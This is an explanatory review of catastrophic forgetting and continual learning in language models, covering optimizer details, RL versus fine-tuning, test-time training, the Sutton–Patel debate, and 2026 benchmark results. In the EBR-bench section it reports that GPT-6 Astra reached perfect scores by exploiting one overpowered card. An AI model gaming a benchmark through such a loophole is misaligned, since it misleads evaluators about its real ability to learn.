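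They also traced much of the forgetting to a detail of standard training. A language model has a set of output weights for each token in its vocabulary. While it trains on Korean, many English tokens never appear as the right answer, so every step adjusts their output weights to make those tokens less likely. The gradients behind these adjustments are tiny, but Adam, the usual variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant, ε. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁸ and ε is also 10⁻⁸, the weight still moves at half the full rate. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts that to a ten-thousandth of the full rate, while a weight with a gradient of 10⁻³ still moves at about 90%.

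Raising ε for the output weights alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven of eight settings, without measurably impairing the learning of Korean. In the eighth, the smallest model had collapsed at its usual learning rate, and raising ε worked only at a lower one. The method helped much less when the new data were English instructions, which use familiar vocabulary. There, most of the forgetting arose in deeper layers whose weights also store the new knowledge. Some forgetting is therefore an avoidable side effect of the training algorithm, but some occurs because old and new knowledge compete for the same weights.

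### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on scores for its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At equal skill on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had kept much more of its earlier ability.

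Their explanation concerns how far the model's behaviour moves. They measured this with the KL divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training, the divergence is

Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y)/π(y)]

Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives each half the time. Reinforcement learning rewards both, so it need not change the balance, and the divergence can stay at 0. If the supervised examples always use the first answer and push its probability to 99%, the divergence rises to about 1.6, although the model is no more accurate. A curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models.

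When Shenfeld and colleagues chose supervised labels that minimized the divergence in the image experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The source of the examples also affects forgetting in language models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model that learned from answers written by a Qwen model forgot much more broadly than another Qwen model did.

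Reinforcement learning has drawbacks too. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in turn, including navigation and financial charts, and found that standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. They argue that earlier tests made it look safer than it is, partly because the models may already have seen the older test datasets during pretraining. They also dispute using the new task to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed, because behaviour can change little on that task and a great deal on a very different old one.

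The gap between the methods also depends on tuning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) showed that supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches improved a model 1.03 percentage points less on a tool-use task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. With suitable settings, a model learned science questions, tool use and legal questions in turn without catastrophic forgetting. But tuning did not always close the gap. On the legal questions alone, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while a method that trains the model on its own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried dozens of settings for each method, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain all of their result. Training on a model's own answers seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it is neither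 necessary nor sufficient to prevent it.

### Continual pretraining and pooled updates

Developers who want to train a model on a large amount of new text can continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting again, which is called continual pretraining. By the end of the original pretraining, the learning rate is usually so low that the model would hardly learn from new text. Developers therefore raise it and then gradually lower it again. Raising it increases forgetting, so they also replay some of the old text.

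Adam Ibrahim and colleagues tested this recipe in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They trained models with 405 million parameters on one collection of English text, then on either a second English collection or German text. They also trained a 10-billion-parameter model on the two English collections in turn. On average, these models performed as well as models retrained from scratch on the old and new text together. Each English collection had 300 billion tokens, so updating a model on the second took about half as much training as starting over.

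Newer results suggest that a small amount of replay can greatly reduce forgetting, especially alongside other methods. In the Korean experiments, Han, Song and Park found that including 1% old material in the training text cut forgetting by 28% in one model and 38% in another. Combined with the change to ε, it cut forgetting by 80% and 74%. Han and colleagues, who proposed the layer-resetting method FIRE, also tested it in continual pretraining. The longer a model's first round of pretraining had continued past its best point, the worse the model did in the second, and FIRE countered this decline. Resetting all the weights worked poorly, although it had done well in their image tests.

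These experiments cover one or two updates, while the Zyphra models went through dozens or hundreds. Continual pretraining is therefore a good way to update a model occasionally, but there is much less evidence that a developer could repeat it indefinitely. A developer whose model stopped learning well could still go back to an earlier copy or retrain from scratch, though this would cost money.

Some products update their models more often. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, does this with Tab, its autocomplete model, and apparently with its coding model, Composer. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Khurram Javed accepted both as examples of continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. Javed said that updating a whole model on a single example damages what it already knows. Pooling data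 from many users helps prevent this for the same reason that shuffling does in ordinary training.

Javed objects that a pooled update does not teach one person's model. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without a "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. A user can put personal information into the model's input, and the model can use it through in-context learning, but the weights stay the same. The results of Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from a narrow dataset without much damage to its old abilities if engineers prepare the data and check those abilities as they tune. Javed's case is harder because one user's data arrive a little at a time and nobody is there to tune each update.

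### Networks that change their weights during use

Another approach is to design a network so that part of it keeps learning while it runs. In *Titans* (2024), Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google added a small memory network to a language model. As the model reads, gradient descent updates the memory's weights, with larger updates for more surprising input, and a decay term gradually removes old content. They reported that Titans could handle inputs of more than 2 million tokens. Behrouz and colleagues extended the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025). Their model, Hope, has several memory blocks that update at different speeds, so that fast blocks learn new details while slow ones preserve older knowledge. This design resembles complementary learning systems.

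Test-time training doesn't use a separate memory network. Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues described a version for long documents in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Their model can look back directly at only about the last 8,000 tokens, so it has to store anything it retains from earlier text in its weights. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on its prediction error for that block, changing only some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Before deployment, the researchers train the starting weights to predict well after these steps have adapted them to a document, whereas ordinary pretraining looks for weights that predict well without further changes.

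With 3 billion parameters and 164 billion tokens of training, the model used longer documents as well as a standard model that can look back at all the earlier text. It was 2.7 times faster on texts of 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding a particular fact hidden in a long text, because its updates compress what it reads and lose details.

A document of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 updates, and the model returns to its starting weights for the next document. Resetting the weights avoids lasting damage, but nothing the model learns from one document carries over to another. The papers that introduced Titans, Hope and this form of test-time training did not test them on anything like the 118 language blocks that the largest Zyphra model went through before its decline, or the 5,000 image tasks in *Nature*. The closest to a test of successive learning was Hope's translation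 test, which involved only two new languages, one after the other.

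## The argument over continual learning and timelines to general AI

Language models in ordinary use keep the same weights from one conversation to the next. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the *Nature* experiments, considers this one of several reasons why they are the wrong route to general AI. He argued this in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*.

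### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton's argument has five premises:

1. Language models imitate people. They learn what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen next in the world.
2. They have no goal in use. A reinforcement-learning program can check an action against the reward that follows, but nothing tells a chatbot whether its reply was the right one. Without such a ground truth, Sutton says, what a model got from imitation can't even count as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth.
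3. They do not change when something surprises them. A model can answer a question about what a user will probably say next, but it makes no lasting adjustment if the user says something else.
4. The world is too big to teach in advance. Sutton calls this the big world hypothesis. New employees become useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have put into a training set.
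5. Methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that keep improving with more computation and experience. This is the "bitter lesson" of his 2019 essay of that name.

He concludes that systems that learn from experience will replace language models, and that a language model is a bad foundation for such a system. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Khurram Javed also called synthetic data a mistake. The big world hypothesis applies to simulators too. Any simulator is far simpler than the world, so an agent has to keep correcting what it learned from one.

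The third and fourth premises support a modest conclusion, that a general AI must learn while it works. The other premises support the stronger claim that language models cannot be the starting point. Patel accepts the modest conclusion and rejects the stronger one, so they disagree mostly about where to start.

Forgetting comes up when Patel asks whether reinforcement learning can transfer skills between situations. Sutton replies that training on one situation always affects behaviour in others, but nothing in gradient descent makes the effect good. He gives catastrophic forgetting as an example of a bad effect. Patel points out that language models have progressed from sums to olympiad problems, and that programming agents increasingly choose good designs from the many that would work. Sutton credits researchers, who adjust a system until it generalizes well. He may be right, but this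 matters little for a forecast if researchers keep succeeding.

Most of Sutton's argument against language models would still hold if forgetting were solved, because he thinks a model that never forgot anything would still imitate people and have no goal. He also thinks forgetting can be solved, and his own alternative stores what it learns in the weights of a neural network, so his objection is not that neural networks forget.

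### Patel's replies

Patel's main reply is that imitation gives a model some correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts supply about ten successes to reinforce. A network with random weights would produce gibberish and might never succeed. Patel cites the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which started as language models and then, in his view, acquired the goal of getting problems right.

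Sutton allows that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but thinks mathematics is a special case. A mathematician works out the consequences of assumptions, which is a form of computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. Sutton says that starting from human knowledge has always failed in practice, though he doesn't claim that it must. He thinks researchers get locked into the approach, but admits that this explanation is speculative. His best example is AlphaZero, which learned games without human knowledge and surpassed its predecessor AlphaGo. But few jobs resemble Go, where a program can easily play millions of games against itself and the winner is always known.

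They also disagree about how people learn. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton accepts this but considers copying a small addition to trial and error, which humans share with other animals. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. But if the aim is to build AI that can do people's work, the ability to copy others may be the valuable part.

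Patel points to in-context learning in response to Sutton's third premise, about surprise. A model working on a math problem will sometimes detect that its approach is wrong and start again with another. This is a real adjustment to new information, so the premise is too strong as Sutton states it. The premise is still true of the model's weights, and the adjustment is lost when the context is gone.

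A week or so later, Patel (2025) returned to the subject in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, where he treats imitation and reinforcement learning as two ends of a continuum. He likens predicting the next token to a very short episode of reinforcement learning, in which the model guesses a token and gets immediate feedback on how good the guess was. In the version on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compares human data to fossil fuels, which were not a permanent source of energy but may have been a necessary step towards better ones. A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* objects to the second premise, arguing that an intelligent system can serve someone else's goals without having its own.

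Patel also suggests that developers could add continual learning to language models, for instance by fine-tuning them during use. Forgetting and loss of plasticity matter much more to this proposal than to Sutton's argument, because Sutton and Javed would start with a new network, while a developer who fine-tunes an existing model every day has to deal with both problems.

### Forecasts and revisions

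Sutton's argument is about which kind of system will reach general AI and doesn't by itself imply a date. Patel has drawn conclusions about dates from continual learning, and they have changed a good deal. Before the interview, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He expected the value of AI to jump once models could learn continually, because copies of a model could work in many jobs and pool what they learned.

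By December 2025, Patel was moderately pessimistic about the short term and very optimistic about the long term. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he noted that laboratories were buying practice environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser and building financial models in Excel. A system that learned as people do would pick these up on the job, so he could not see why anyone who expected such a system soon would be enthusiastic about this kind of training. The two positions are compatible, however, if the training produces models that can help invent such a system, which is close to what Patel now believes.

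Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that general AI was still a decade away. He called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, reports that Karpathy considered his forecast five to ten times more pessimistic than those in his social circle, which would put theirs at one or two years. Even a prominent pessimist, then, expected general AI fairly soon. Mowshowitz was not convinced that continual learning was the obstacle. He thought the more important difference between people and models was that people need far fewer examples to learn.

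In November 2026, Patel sharply shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier that year he would have put at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He expects AI to match the best human researchers at AI research before that, within a couple of years or even months. Part of his evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluation organization that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

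Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Of GPT-6, he says, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." But he no longer treats continual learning as a prerequisite for the largest gains. He now expects models without it to become good enough at AI research to bring about general progress, which would presumably include better ways of learning.

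This depends on whether AI research has clear measures of success. Cindy Wu argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague concepts into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

How quickly a system learns a new game is a reasonable measure of learning over hours or days, but learning over years is harder to test. If the law that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted holds, a researcher would have to train a model of useful size on trillions of tokens before its plasticity started to fall. Automated researchers would have to do the same, unless they found a test that needed less training and still predicted the result. AI may therefore improve more slowly at long-term learning than at mathematics,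 where a computer can check a proof as soon as someone has written it.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of an AI able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He agreed that shorter timelines were right but worried that some people were overreacting.

### The laboratories' answers

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that the industry may not need a separate solution to continual learning, because pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, reinforcement learning gives it skills, and a long context lets it absorb the details of a particular job. This answers the big world hypothesis, since the details that nobody could have taught in advance would go into the model's input instead of its weights.

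The difficulty is that even the largest contexts now hold only around a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, which a person could read in about 50 hours. That is a lot of documents for a new employee but much less than a year's experience. Models also don't always use the space well. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tested models on a board game with two settings for compaction, in which software replaces a model's accumulated context with a summary. One setting compacted at 250,000 tokens and the other when the context was about 90% full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the earlier compaction, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse, so at least one recent model does benefit from a very long context.

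Amodei also told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that leaving continual learning out might be a safety measure. Laboratories test a model before releasing it, and a model that kept learning could acquire dangerous abilities after the tests. Epoch AI makes the same point about learning through practice. In the Patel interview, Sutton warns that an AI that merged knowledge from other copies into its own network might take in something that changed or destroyed it. If laboratories hold continual learning back for such reasons, its absence from their products is weaker evidence that they could not build it.

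OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, declaring that the AGI era had begun, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The article connects his declaration with Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which matched human performance. The test measures how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. By Patel's standard, which includes learning a job as a person does, the declaration was premature. Google researchers have built models with memories that keep learning during use, such as Titans and Hope, so at least some people at the company consider the problem worth solving.

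### Evidence from 2026

EBR-bench tests fairly directly whether models get better at an unfamiliar task by practising it. The models play part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play that part. Epoch chose the game because models were unlikely to have memorized it. Each model played 10 or 30 times, could take notes, and was told that only the last fifth of its games would count.

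In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), scores stayed flat with practice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained far below an expert who had completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones, but only because they started higher. Poor tactics were part of the problem. Damage uses up the player's cards, and the day ends when they run out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round to damage, compared with about 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few of the available decks, even though the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst.

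Epoch then gave the models an expert's written advice, and they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect. The models could thus use good notes without any change to their weights, but in July they could not write such notes themselves.

Three months later, in an October update, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has since banned. Epoch now reports that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

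A stronger model might score higher simply because it starts better, so Epoch measures learning by comparing a model's result after eight practice games with its result when it plays only two games and both count. A model that completes 12 objectives with practice and 7 without has a learning score of 5. In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 5 in one experimental setting, and other leading models had reached 2 to 3.

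In this test, a model can plausibly learn only through its notes and the summaries of its earlier context, so these gains did not require a solution to catastrophic forgetting or loss of plasticity. The gains are modest, however, and in earlier experiments Epoch found that raising the number of games from 10 to 18 made little difference. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and failed to correct contradictions. It also thought the set-up held the models back, so their real ability may be higher.

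ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides stronger evidence of quick learning. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to complete levels in unfamiliar environments. But mastering a small environment is much easier than learning a job over several months.

*Continual Learning Bench* uses tasks closer to ordinary work, drawn from six fields that include software engineering, disease forecasting and database queries. The tasks in each field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent, so a system that learns from the early tasks should do better on the later ones. The benchmark is meant to separate this improvement from the ability a model starts with, and the paper concludes that better continual-learning systems are still needed.

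Agents can forget even when their weights are frozen. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gradually gave agents with fixed weights more tools, written skills and specialist helpers, and the agents sometimes failed at tasks they had previously solved. In the worst case, a measure of performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%, probably because a longer list of options makes it harder to choose the right one. Developers who store new knowledge outside the weights avoid interference between weights but may run into this problem instead.

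Laboratories can also compensate by releasing new models often. Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, reports that within months leading models went from barely winning that card game to winning over 90% of the time at its easiest setting. The improvement came from successive models rather than from a single model practicing. Frequent releases can keep general skills current, but they won't teach a model the preferences of one company's clients.

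The year's mathematical results are the most impressive evidence on Patel's side. In October, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI has also produced hundreds of results that, as Patel notes, leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades. If these systems' weights were fixed after training, as is usual, none of the results needed continual learning in the weights. A model can also use its written work as memory by reading back what it has already proved.

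These results are evidence against Sutton's claim that imitation is a bad foundation, since general-purpose language models with further training reached the top of a very hard field. They are weaker evidence against his claim about learning from the world, because he had already treated mathematics as a separate case and a proof does not depend on the habits of a particular client.

AI research falls between mathematics and ordinary jobs. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But the acceleration METR found there was on well-scoped tasks, which probably depend less than most jobs on knowledge picked up over months. So the evidence supports Patel's forecast about AI research more than it counts against Sutton's point about the big world.
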